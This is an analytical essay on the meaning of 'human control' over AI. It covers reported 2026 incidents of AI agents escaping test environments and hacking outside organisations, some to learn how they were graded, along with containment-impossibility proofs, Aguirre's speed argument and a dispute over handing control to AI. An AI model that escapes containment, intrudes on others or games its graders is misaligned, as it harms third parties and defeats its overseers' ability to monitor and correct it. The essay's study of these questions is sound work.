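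Facebook's engineers kept command of the chatbots throughout. Even if they had shut them down in a fright, that would have shown they were still in command. The failure was in regulation, because the chatbots' language drifted and no feedback corrected it until the researchers changed the set-up. The episode did touch on one serious problem, since people can't easily check messages that programs exchange in a shorthand nobody can read. Most headlines turned that into a story about machines escaping human control.

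### "Escaping human control" in autumn 2026

The reports of 2026 had a much stronger factual basis. Over the summer, AI agents at several companies had got out of their test environments and hacked into other organisations. The question is whether "escaped human control" accurately describes these incidents.

Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents "escaped a controlled test". A controlled test is usually one with carefully chosen conditions, as in a controlled experiment, but the word "escaped" also suggests that the agents got out of people's control. Reuters also reported that neither company knew about the intrusion at first. So restriction had failed, and checking had failed too, at least for a time. This doesn't imply that anyone tried to stop the agents and couldn't.

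*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an AP story on ABC7 dated 14 September 2026, described a revived debate over whether advanced AI "could escape human control". It explained that an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was asked to perform. This definition is broad enough to include an agent that tidied a folder nobody had mentioned, even if its owner could still turn it off immediately. The story also noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so those guardrails hadn't failed.

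One statement in the story did support the stronger sense. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. People might be unable to stop such a swarm. But this was a conditional forecast, whereas the hacking had already happened. A reader who sees both described as escape may take the hacking for a small version of the takeover. The hacking might be an early sign of a takeover, but showing this requires an argument about what more capable agents would do.

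According to the story's short history, Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue "their own objectives" and that people would be unable to stop them. Wiener actually warned about the objectives that people put into machines. Arthur Samuel had made a similar mistake in 1960 when he tried to refute Wiener.

Two days later another AP story, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), had a subheading saying that concerns about AI "evading human control have intensified". Most of the proposals in the story were about other things. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have offices, badges and laptops inside AI companies, which is control in the sense of checking. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted development to be slower than it otherwise could be. Chris Lehane, also of OpenAI, listed "preserving human control" among the aims for international agreements, but didn't specify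 who would control what. The subheading fairly described people's fears, and checking and delay might both help to prevent an escape, but none of these three proposals included a report of an AI evading control.

By October, AP was describing the risk that powerful models "could evade human control and hurt humanity" as an increasingly pressing concern, again without reporting that it had happened. In late November, Axios reported a quarrel among AI leaders over surrendering human free will, where the issue was people giving control away rather than AI taking it.

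The 2026 incidents were more serious than the chatbot episode of 2017. The chatbots wrote bad English inside an experiment, while the 2026 agents broke into computers belonging to organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The phrase "out of control" described the chatbots poorly and the agents only vaguely.

### When control is objectionable

Polls and news reports mostly assume that more human control over AI is better. The philosopher Sven Nyholm disputes this in *A new control problem?* (2022), arguing that the value of control depends on who controls whom or what. People admire self-control, such as a gymnast's, for its own sake. They may also value control over their surroundings for its own sake, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum counts political participation and the right to own property as control of this kind. But it is wrong for one adult to seek complete control over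 another, as in the extreme case of slavery.

Nyholm applies this to machines in two ways. If a machine were ever a moral person, complete control over it would wrong it. He doubts that this will happen and relies more on an argument about symbolism. A robot that looks and behaves like a person represents one, even if it has no mind, so wanting complete control over it can represent wanting complete control over a person, which would be wrong. He calls the resulting problem a "control dilemma", because losing control of such a robot might be dangerous but keeping control might be objectionable.

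Nyholm's main examples are robots. Elon Musk promised in 2021 that the Tesla Bot would be slow enough to outrun and weak enough to overpower. Nyholm sees little reason to give such a machine a human shape. He is more troubled by complete control over Erica, a robot that looks like a woman, than by the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's control over a robotic copy of himself, which might count as an extended form of self-control. He recommends avoiding humanlike robots unless there is a strong reason to build them, such as therapy for autistic children, and building AI systems that people can regard as extensions of their own agency.

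The argument from symbolism holds only to the extent that controlling a humanlike robot seems to endorse controlling people. Crash-test dummies look like people, and engineers smash them into walls without seeming to endorse violence, because everyone knows what the dummies are for. Nyholm partly allows for this when he suggests controlling humanlike robots in a way that signals distaste for controlling people. His advice has also become harder to follow since the article appeared, a few weeks before ChatGPT. He expected the less troubling systems to be mostly computer programs or robots without a human form, but hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots, which have no bodies, much as they talk to each other.

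In a 2023 reply, the philosopher Daniela Vacek proposed replacing complete control with considerable control. She also denied that control over another person is wrong by default. It can be acceptable, or even desirable, when one person acts on another's behalf or is responsible for what the other does. An employer who is liable for a driver's accidents may reasonably set his route and take him off the road when he is ill. On this view, limited control over a humanlike robot may also be desirable, and its resemblance to control over a person is not a sufficient objection.

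Nyholm's analysis of control helps show how much room there is between the extremes. He lists five dimensions: whether a thing follows one's wishes, whether one understands it, whether one can monitor it, whether one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. Complete control requires the same person or group to have all five in full. A brake provides only part of the last two. A passenger who can pull a train's emergency cord has no power over what the driver thinks or does off duty.

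Suppose a government proposes that robots in care homes "must remain under human control". One listener takes "control" to mean the ability to stop a robot. She imagines a robot lifting her father out of bed at the wrong angle and a nurse hitting a red button, and she only wants to know whether the button works. Another listener takes it to mean domination. He imagines a manufacturer that can rewrite the personality of a companion robot his mother has talked to every day for three years, at any time and without asking her or the robot. He may object on the robot's behalf or on his mother's.

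If the proposal said "anyone in the room can stop the robot" and "the manufacturer can rewrite its personality at any time", the two might well both accept the first and reject the second, which would mean they had only been arguing about the word "control". But he may think that the robot has interests that stopping it would harm, in which case they disagree about what the robot is. Or the red button may be in a ministry and stop every care robot in the country at once. She might still call that a brake, while he would point out that it gives the ministry a great deal of power over everyone who needs lifting out of bed.

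## Arguments that advanced AI cannot be controlled

Some researchers argue that no safeguard would work on a sufficiently advanced AI, and a few offer proofs. These arguments are easier to assess once we know which kind of impossibility they claim. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that people use "impossible" in two ways. It can mean that a mathematical proof rules something out, or "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky admitted that he had always meant the latter.

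### Containment and the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a proof. It starts from a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s, which showed that no program can correctly tell, in every case, whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. A program that keeps adding 1 until the total is negative, for example, will run for ever.

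Suppose somebody had such a program, called Halt. She could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs for ever if Halt's answer is yes and stops if it is no. If she gives Contrary its own text, Halt's answer is wrong either way, so Halt cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. That strategy would need a program, Harm, to decide whether any given program would hurt people. The proof shows that Harm cannot exist either:

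1. Take any program T, with an input I, and ask whether it ever stops.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and then runs a routine known to harm people.
3. HaltHarm does harm if T stops. If T never stops, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine.
4. Anyone who had Harm could therefore apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops.
5. No program can do that for every T and I, so no program can do what Harm is supposed to do.

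To extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence, the researchers assume that a superintelligence could run any program and could receive any input from the world. A checker would then have to work for every program and every input.

The proof shows that no checker can be right about every possible program, but safety doesn't always require one that is. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about numbers and launch a missile if it finds one. A checker would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether this program is harmful. But a cautious guard can prevent the launch without settling it, by refusing to run the program or by running it on a computer with no connection to any missiles. The guard may be blocking a harmless program, which the paper's definition of containment doesn't allow.

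A time limit helps too. If an AI may run a program for at most a million steps, a checker can run it in isolation for that long and see whether it reaches the harmful routine. This works only because the proof puts the harm in a labelled routine. An AI's advice on pesticides might ruin the soil ten years later, and no line of code would be marked as the cause. The proof assumes that people can define harm precisely, which may be the hardest part of containing a real system.

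Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions may exist, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero. They also note that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety. Engineers can prove that some restricted kinds of program are safe, as they have for train scheduling. But the researchers think that an AI meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions.

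Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) disagreed. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that what cannot be proved for arbitrary programs may still be provable for a particular one, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general method can identify it for every size. Alfonseca and colleagues' 2021 article mentioned about 40 five-state machines whose behaviour nobody had settled, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof.

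CSER also argued that developers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but this ability doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to calculate for reasons. People are still hard to predict in practice, but developers can design a program to be more predictable. Developments since then partly favour Alfonseca's side of this disagreement about design, because companies now sell AI agents that routinely write and run code. But when agents got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, people had disabled some of the guardrails and were slow to notice the intrusions. Leaving the guardrails on would have helped, and a perfect program for detecting harmful code might have too.

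### How "contained" became "controlled"

The article uses "the control problem" in two senses. The phrase first has Bostrom's meaning, the problem of getting a superintelligence to act in people's interests. A few pages later, it means a function, Control(R, D), which allows a program to run if and only if it will do no harm. The proof is about this function, which combines perfect checking with restriction. It does not rule out solving Bostrom's problem, for example by building an AI with good aims, even if no checker could certify every program the AI might run.

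The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, stated the conclusion more broadly. It said the calculations showed that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". Near the end, it gives the narrower result that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. The trade press repeated the broader claim. Two days later, Technology Decisions ran the headline *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021), followed by "Scientists think not", and ProcessOnline published *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021) the following week.

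The theorem has no bearing on off switches, but most readers of those headlines would take "control" to mean command and conclude that nobody could direct a superintelligence or switch it off. A user can close a frozen program without knowing whether it would ever have stopped by itself. There may be good reasons to fear that a superintelligence would disable its switch, but they concern its aims and abilities, not the halting problem.

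If Alfonseca's group and CSER avoided the words "control" and "contain", they could agree that no procedure correctly judges every program, and that people can still establish a good deal about particular programs. They would still disagree about whether a useful superintelligence must be able to run any program.

### Four ways to stop a car

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader case. He defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He focuses on the hardest version, controlling a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, but accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

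Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What is left to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | Whether, when and where to stop |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder | Whether to stop |
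| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop | Whether to stop, if the guess is right |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because exercise would do the passenger good | Nothing |

He then argues that if people stay in control, the AI may do harm, because people give ambiguous, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders. If the AI decides instead, it may keep everyone safe and happy, but people are not in control. The intermediate kinds of control only shift some decisions between people and the AI. He concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety.

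The argument uses "control" only in the sense of command, but it requires command to guarantee safety, which command has never done. If a driver steers a car with perfect brakes and steering into a river, most people would say that the driver had control and used it badly. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic, draws the same distinction. It defines control as the ability to influence a system to reach the states one wants, and adds that this isn't sufficient for safety, since people often make unsafe choices. By that definition, Yampolskiy's explicit control is control. The dilemma then shows that control doesn't guarantee safety, which is true but much less alarming than a proof that people can't have control.

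The four kinds also describe only how the car responds to a single order. Suppose the car heads for the rest stop, and the passenger says, "No, here, I've just seen my brother." If the car pulls over, she is still in command despite its wrong guess. She would even keep some command over the car that drives to the gym if it took her home when she objected. Command depends on who prevails when the two disagree, and a car that interprets orders very freely could still give way. This reply is weaker for an AI that acts too fast for anyone to object, or that is good at talking people out of their objections.

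Who gives the orders also matters. Yampolskiy observes, "If a random user is allowed to control AI you are not controlling it." That is a good reason to divide control among different people. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to run over a cyclist and it refuses, as the law requires, the passenger has less control but the public has more. So control and safety can increase together when people share control. Yampolskiy could reply that lawmakers may make mistakes, but the same is true of people who make other safety decisions, such as where to put a railway crossing.

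Yampolskiy expects AI to become safer but never 100% safe, and holds that where human extinction is possible there is "no such thing as partial safety". Small risks do add up. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year, repeated for 1,000 years, gives about a 63% chance of at least one. But if the risk were 1% in the first decade and halved in every decade after that, the total would never exceed 2%. A world with a 2% risk is not fully safe, but it is very different from one in which disaster is nearly certain. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), concludes in its abstract that people cannot "fully" control advanced AI, and because of the word "fully", that conclusion could hold in either world.

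Yampolskiy's own survey of opinions includes other researchers who are more hopeful. Tobias Baumann put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators, in a narrow sense, at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for other people's views. One of his reasons was that developers can choose an AI's internal structure and goals, which employers can't do with their staff. Yudkowsky objected that calling the problem impossible rules out every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute the claim. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has proved the problem solvable, and that the optimists mostly offer opinions. That criticism is fair, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable.

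He also quotes another writer's "theorem" that nobody can solve the *global* control problem, which is to keep every advanced AI from escaping human control. Proving one AI safe would not be enough, because somebody could copy it, remove the safety features and spread the altered version too widely for anyone to recall. Somebody else could also invent an equally capable AI without any safety features and spread that.

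The conclusion follows only because the proof includes the theft and the distribution as steps. People carry out both, and guards, export controls or the police might stop them. The theorem is therefore about whether governments can control people who want to spread dangerous software, and it gives no reason to think that the original AI was out of control.

### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes the most detailed recent argument that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. His paper *Control Inversion* (2025) first lists five requirements for meaningful human control. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Under this report's five senses of control, understanding belongs mainly to control as checking, and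 setting boundaries to control as restriction. The other three requirements are forms of command.

Aguirre gives three reasons why people could not keep these abilities. Control puts people in conflict with something faster and more capable. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ from people so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be "either impossible or meaningless". Companies racing each other also have strong incentives to delegate to AI and neglect safeguards.

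He illustrates the second reason with a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. If she spends five minutes on a memo, the staff wait more than four hours for her answer. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 435* that the employees mean well but can't keep stopping for her, so they develop procedures for getting round her, and more and more decisions move to people who can make them in time.

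The figure of 50 is within the range some developers expect. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes future AI models that absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The physical world would slow them down. Crops, for example, would still take a season to grow, so the story fits software and finance better than farming.

Suppose the company has 1,000 employees, who each make ten decisions in an eight-hour day. They make 500,000 decisions during the slow executive's eight-hour day. If she reviews one every five minutes, she sees 96 of them, or about one in 5,000. An ordinary chief executive would see about one in 100. The ordinary executive also understands and overrides little of what her staff do, yet people say she runs the company.

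So the story supports Aguirre only if the slow executive has lost something that an ordinary one keeps. She keeps her authority, because everyone still recognises her right to decide, and a loyal company would still obey her orders to change its aims, leave a market or close down. But she loses the chance to correct mistakes before they grow. If she takes a week's holiday, she returns to a company nearly a year older. An ordinary executive also relies on managers and auditors who live at the same speed as everyone else. With AI, anyone fast enough to do those jobs would probably be another AI, which the people at the top would have to trust.

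Aguirre's other comparisons make the gap wider. He asks readers to imagine being a newly created AI loyal to its creator, a potted fern that has left some notes and can answer one question a week. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), he compares people controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. But a fern doesn't want anything from General Motors, so it would not be in control even if the company ran slowly enough for it. A person who could answer one question a week would have more control than a fern. A homeowner who is abroad and writes to her gardener every Sunday can have the roses dug up, even though she has no say over when he waters them.

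In the same interview, Aguirre calls autonomy and control almost antithetical, because autonomy means continuing without human input and control requires that input. This treats control as constant supervision. A dishwasher runs for an hour without input, but its owner still controls it because she chose the programme and can open the door. Autonomy and control conflict only if a system continues despite someone's attempt to intervene, or if nobody can tell when to intervene.

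Aguirre also draws on control theory, where the obvious support for the argument is Ashby's law of requisite variety. The law limits what a regulator with few responses can achieve, but it doesn't rule out preventing every harm with a single stop switch, provided the switch works. Suppose an AI can take 1,000 different actions, half of them harmful, and its overseer can only allow or stop each one. If different actions always led to different outcomes under the same response, the law would leave at least 500 possible outcomes, however the overseer responded. But every stopped action has the same outcome, in which nothing happens, so this limit doesn't apply.

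The difficulty is getting any use out of the AI. To allow the 500 harmless actions, she has to recognise them, and a regulator's performance is limited by the information it receives. If the AI proposes 100 actions a second and she can judge one every ten seconds, she has time for one in 1,000. She must either allow the rest without checking them or make the AI wait. In the interview, Aguirre accepts that a system that repeatedly needs approval can run only as fast as the person approving its actions.

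That leaves an uncomfortable choice between control and speed, but it doesn't make control impossible. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* similarly argues that people need time to make choices that are better than random, so if events move fast enough, they may have no meaningful part in what happens. Whether events move that fast depends partly on whether anyone is willing to slow them down, so Aguirre's claim about speed depends partly on his claim about competition. If one company makes its AI wait for approval and its rival doesn't, the careful company may lose its customers. In that case, "cannot control" would mean that people could have kept control, but nobody was willing to risk losing customers by doing so alone.

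The argument might not apply to a weaker standard than Aguirre's five properties. *Position* calls a system controllable if it remains subject to explicit authority, so that people can stop, override, redirect, constrain and audit it even when its normal behaviour is unsafe or in dispute. This standard doesn't require anyone to understand every decision or keep up with the AI. An AI working at 50 times human speed could meet this standard if it halted whenever someone told it to, so a difference in speed alone would not make control impossible.

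The weaker standard loses some of the benefits of control. A house owner who can stop her gardener but learns of his mistakes a month later can't stop him in time. The standard also doesn't address an AI that doesn't want to stop, and Aguirre's argument about conflict applies fully to that case. A user in the forum discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* proposed an AI whose goal is to give people as much actual control as possible, and which could manipulate them but doesn't want to. Another participant doubted that "control" would mean anything if the AI was clever enough to get people to ask for whatever it wanted. Aguirre would probably classify the proposal as alignment, since it works only because of what the AI wants. He compares aligned AI to parents, who try hard to keep their children safe but are not under their children's control. Someone who calls the proposal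 "control" could accept all of this and disagree only about the label.

Aguirre also qualifies his conclusion. In March 2025, he called superhuman general-purpose AI "inherently uncontrollable" in *Keep the Future Human*. The later *Control Inversion* says people might in theory control a superintelligence if they built it from formally verified parts and expanded its abilities gradually and very carefully, though this would mean reversing nearly all current priorities. Its claim is therefore about how companies build AI now. Aguirre wants them to build tools instead, which can be very capable as long as they do not combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence.

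### Hinton's rival and LeCun's design

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, have publicly disagreed about whether people can control machines more intelligent than themselves. In a CNN interview in May 2023, soon after he left Google, Hinton said there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, he said the only good example he knew of was a baby controlling its mother.

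LeCun had already proposed a different kind of machine in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, one that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the plan with the lowest "cost". The designers hard-wire part of that cost so that learning can't change it. LeCun later called the approach objective-driven AI. He considers such a system controllable by design because it can only pursue the objectives people give it, within the guardrails they set. He has argued that ordinary language models are not controllable in this way, and that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate.

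Hinton takes his examples from animals and people, which evolved with their own aims, so "control" in his argument means command over something that may resist. LeCun uses it for the designer's choice of what the machine will try to do, a choice made before there is a machine that could resist. Hinton and LeCun could both be right. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, accept that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape, but also that its designers get to decide its goals.

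Hinton's generalisation also becomes weaker if "control" means restriction or authority rather than command. Prison guards hold prisoners who are cleverer than they are, and voters can dismiss a minister who knows far more economics. But the differences in intelligence are small, and thousands of other people support the guards and the voters, so it is hard to know how far these examples apply to a superintelligence.

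Hinton's and LeCun's views moved closer in August 2025. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton said that trying to keep AI submissive would not work, because much more intelligent systems would find ways round the restrictions. He suggested building in something like a maternal instinct, so that AI would care about people even when it was more powerful than they were. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. The guardrails he wanted to hard-wire included submission to humans and empathy.

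Hinton and LeCun were now both proposing to give AI the right drives from the start, but they had different drives in mind. Hinton wanted AI to care for people as a mother cares for her baby, which includes taking scissors away from the baby even when it objects. People would be looked after but would not be in command, which is close to what Yampolskiy calls delegated control. LeCun wanted AI to submit to people, so it would hand the scissors back. His version keeps people in command, but some of them may give bad orders.

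They also disagree about whether the built-in objectives will be the ones their designers intended. Suppose an objective-driven car has to minimise journey time, with a huge penalty for any plan in which it predicts hitting a pedestrian. It can take a main road in 30 minutes or cut across a school playground in 20. If it learned about playgrounds from footage taken in the holidays, it may predict that the playground will be empty and drive across it on a Monday morning. The designers wanted the car to avoid all children, but the guardrail penalises only the collisions the car predicts, so it works as written and the playground route still scores best.

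LeCun regards this as an engineering problem, which developers can solve by testing and improving the objectives and predictions as they go, much as engineers have done with aircraft. Hinton is much less confident that they will solve it before the systems are so powerful that a mistake can't be corrected. The OpenAI agents that hacked another company to find out how they were being graded were pursuing an objective nobody had meant to give them, which supports Hinton's worry. But they were not built to LeCun's design, so they are weak evidence about how well it would work. A test of his design would have to put an objective-driven system in situations its designers had not foreseen, starting with ones in which a mistake would do little damage.

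## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

In the autumn of 2026, writers and AI executives argued about whether people should want to keep control of machines much more intelligent than themselves, whereas Hinton and LeCun had disagreed about whether people could. A handover means deliberately giving AI systems the final say over society's direction. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in November that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Only a transfer by design is a handover, so the term excludes both an AI that escapes its developers and gradual disempowerment, in which nobody decides to give up control.

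The people in this dispute often used "control", "agency", "decision-making power" and "free will" interchangeably. Several of these people ran competing companies.

### Government as a service

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay, "Against Against Handover", in which he likened government to a service that could be automated. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, understands him to favour "God", one of several versions of handover he described. In that version, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

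The comparison with a service is somewhat persuasive. A resident whose bins are emptied on time rarely minds whether a person or a program planned the lorry's route, and much of government, such as issuing passports and deciding where to put fire stations, is similar. If an AI did all of it with fewer mistakes and no bribes, keeping human officials would leave people worse off to preserve a say that most of them barely have. One voter among 50 million has almost no influence over how her country is run, and she might reasonably give that up for a hospital that works.

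Governments also have to decide what to do when people want different things. Suppose half a town wants a bypass and the other half wants to keep the wood in its way. A well-informed AI might find a better compromise than the council, but if the council decides, the losing side can try to vote it out. And if a godlike AI arranged the whole world, people dissatisfied with it could not switch to a competitor, as customers usually can.

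Alexander sets the condition that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned. Teslo finds it unclear how they could ever do so. If they can't, she and Alexander could agree that nobody should hand over control in practice, but they would still disagree about whether a handover would be good if the AI really were benevolent.

### Teslo and Ball on self-determination

Ruxandra Teslo published her essay on 11 November. It opens with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented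 to AI rule.

Her objection holds even if the AI never makes a mistake. Elon Musk, whose company competes in AI, has predicted that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". A Labrador may be warmer and better fed than a wild dog, but it has no say in where it lives. A referendum on handover would meet part of the objection about consent, since people could vote for it. But their grandchildren might be unable to repeal that decision, even though they could repeal most others made by earlier voters.

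Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, lectured at Harvard on 22 October about handing control to AI. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own. The title is his term for the AI industry's acceptance that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said people accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that he despises the consensus and rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy".

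Ball also thinks the forecast is too confident. He argued that if someone had described today's AI systems five or ten years ago to people who believe the forecast, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is evidence against their sense of timing, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because companies may be keeping their staff only while AI still needs people to work alongside it. Ball accepted that he could be wrong, and said that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

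Expecting a handover is different from wanting one, so the number of supporters depends on which is counted. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The man at the start of her essay could be counted either way, because he disliked handover but preferred it to the only alternative he could see.

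### The Axios report and Amodei's reply

In early November, Altman said that a promise to cure cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if it means that "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future". On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Neither named Anthropic, although both their companies compete with it.

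In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that leaders of other AI companies increasingly objected to a view she described as common at Anthropic. On this view, humanity "should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI systems". Her sources said that some employees believed people would, and in many cases should, hand over authority instead of fighting to keep control. By her summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it becomes irrational, or even unethical, not to hand over control. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers.

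Mills supported the report with remarks that Amodei had made in public:

- In "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over" to AI (February 2026).
- Democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first (also February).
- AI systems would lead research groups and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around" (November 2024).
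- In one possible future economy, AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values (2024).

She also quoted him as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions than AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that he had often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

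Amodei replied on X the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, just as people should reject autocracy even if it makes decisions more efficiently. In his view, the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought automating more of these tasks could save lives. But he also thought automation might need to slow down or stop if it threatened severe job losses, or if AI was helping to build its successors without adequate supervision.

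He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talked about human control while building the same kinds of product. Amodei had a commercial interest himself, since Anthropic had listed on the stock market a week earlier and a chief executive who seemed to want AI to rule would have been awkward for its new shareholders. Axios stood by the report.

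The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic. He pointed to other essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight. These support his denial but don't explain what he had meant about distributing resources.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out their position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to "maximize human empowerment", which they consider a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their strongest commitment, that OpenAI would prefer to have no superintelligence if building it meant giving up humanity's control over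 its future.

The post proposes that all the leading companies accept limits, which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which the company calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Lower scores are better, and a model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10. Models have been better than people at predicting the next token for years, so perplexity is more useful for ranking models against each other than for showing how far they exceed people, and it doesn't measure whether anyone could stop them.

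The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in a brief commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could hold a company back if somebody enforced it. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

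OpenAI would also gain something from shared limits, which would protect a cautious company from less cautious rivals and would probably hurt the leading company most. Mills described Anthropic as the leader. But the limits would bind OpenAI as well, and a rule that benefits one company can also be good for everyone else.

### Four things people can hand over

The examples in the dispute range from a car journey to world government. They are easier to compare if we ask which of four powers people would be giving the AI: carrying out the task, choosing the means, choosing the goal, or taking the decision back.

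| Example | Who carries it out | Who chooses the means | Who chooses the goal | Who can take the decision back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | AI | AI chooses the lane and speed | The passenger chooses the destination | The passenger can end the journey, and lawmakers can ban the cars |
| Designing a cancer drug | AI | AI chooses the molecule | People choose the disease | Regulators can reject or withdraw the drug |
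| Leading a research group | People and AI | AI | AI chooses the questions, within a field the funder supports | The funder, if it can still judge the work |
| Distributing income | AI | AI | AI, if it decides what deserves a reward | Voters, if their laws can still overrule it |
| Governing the world as "God" | AI | AI | AI | Probably only the AI |

The car and the drug are the easiest cases to defend, because people still choose the goal and can change their minds. They show that a person can give up many decisions without losing command. For example, a passenger who leaves the braking to the car still chooses to visit her sister.

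The other examples need more detail to show whether the AI would be governing. An AI that distributes income might apply a formula that parliament passed and can repeal. It would then have less power than many central banks, which choose interest rates themselves. But if it decided which kinds of life deserve a reward and nobody could overrule it, it would be governing by any reasonable standard. Mills's summary of Amodei's 2024 essay fits either arrangement. Deriving the system from human values would affect what the AI chose, but wouldn't let anyone reverse its choices.

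"Life-critical cases" are just as varied. An AI that brakes before a collision carries out a goal that nearly everybody shares, while one that decides whether the last donated liver goes to a young drinker or an old teetotaller is choosing between goals. Someone could want to "turn it over" to AI when the task is braking and still want a panel of people to decide who gets the liver.

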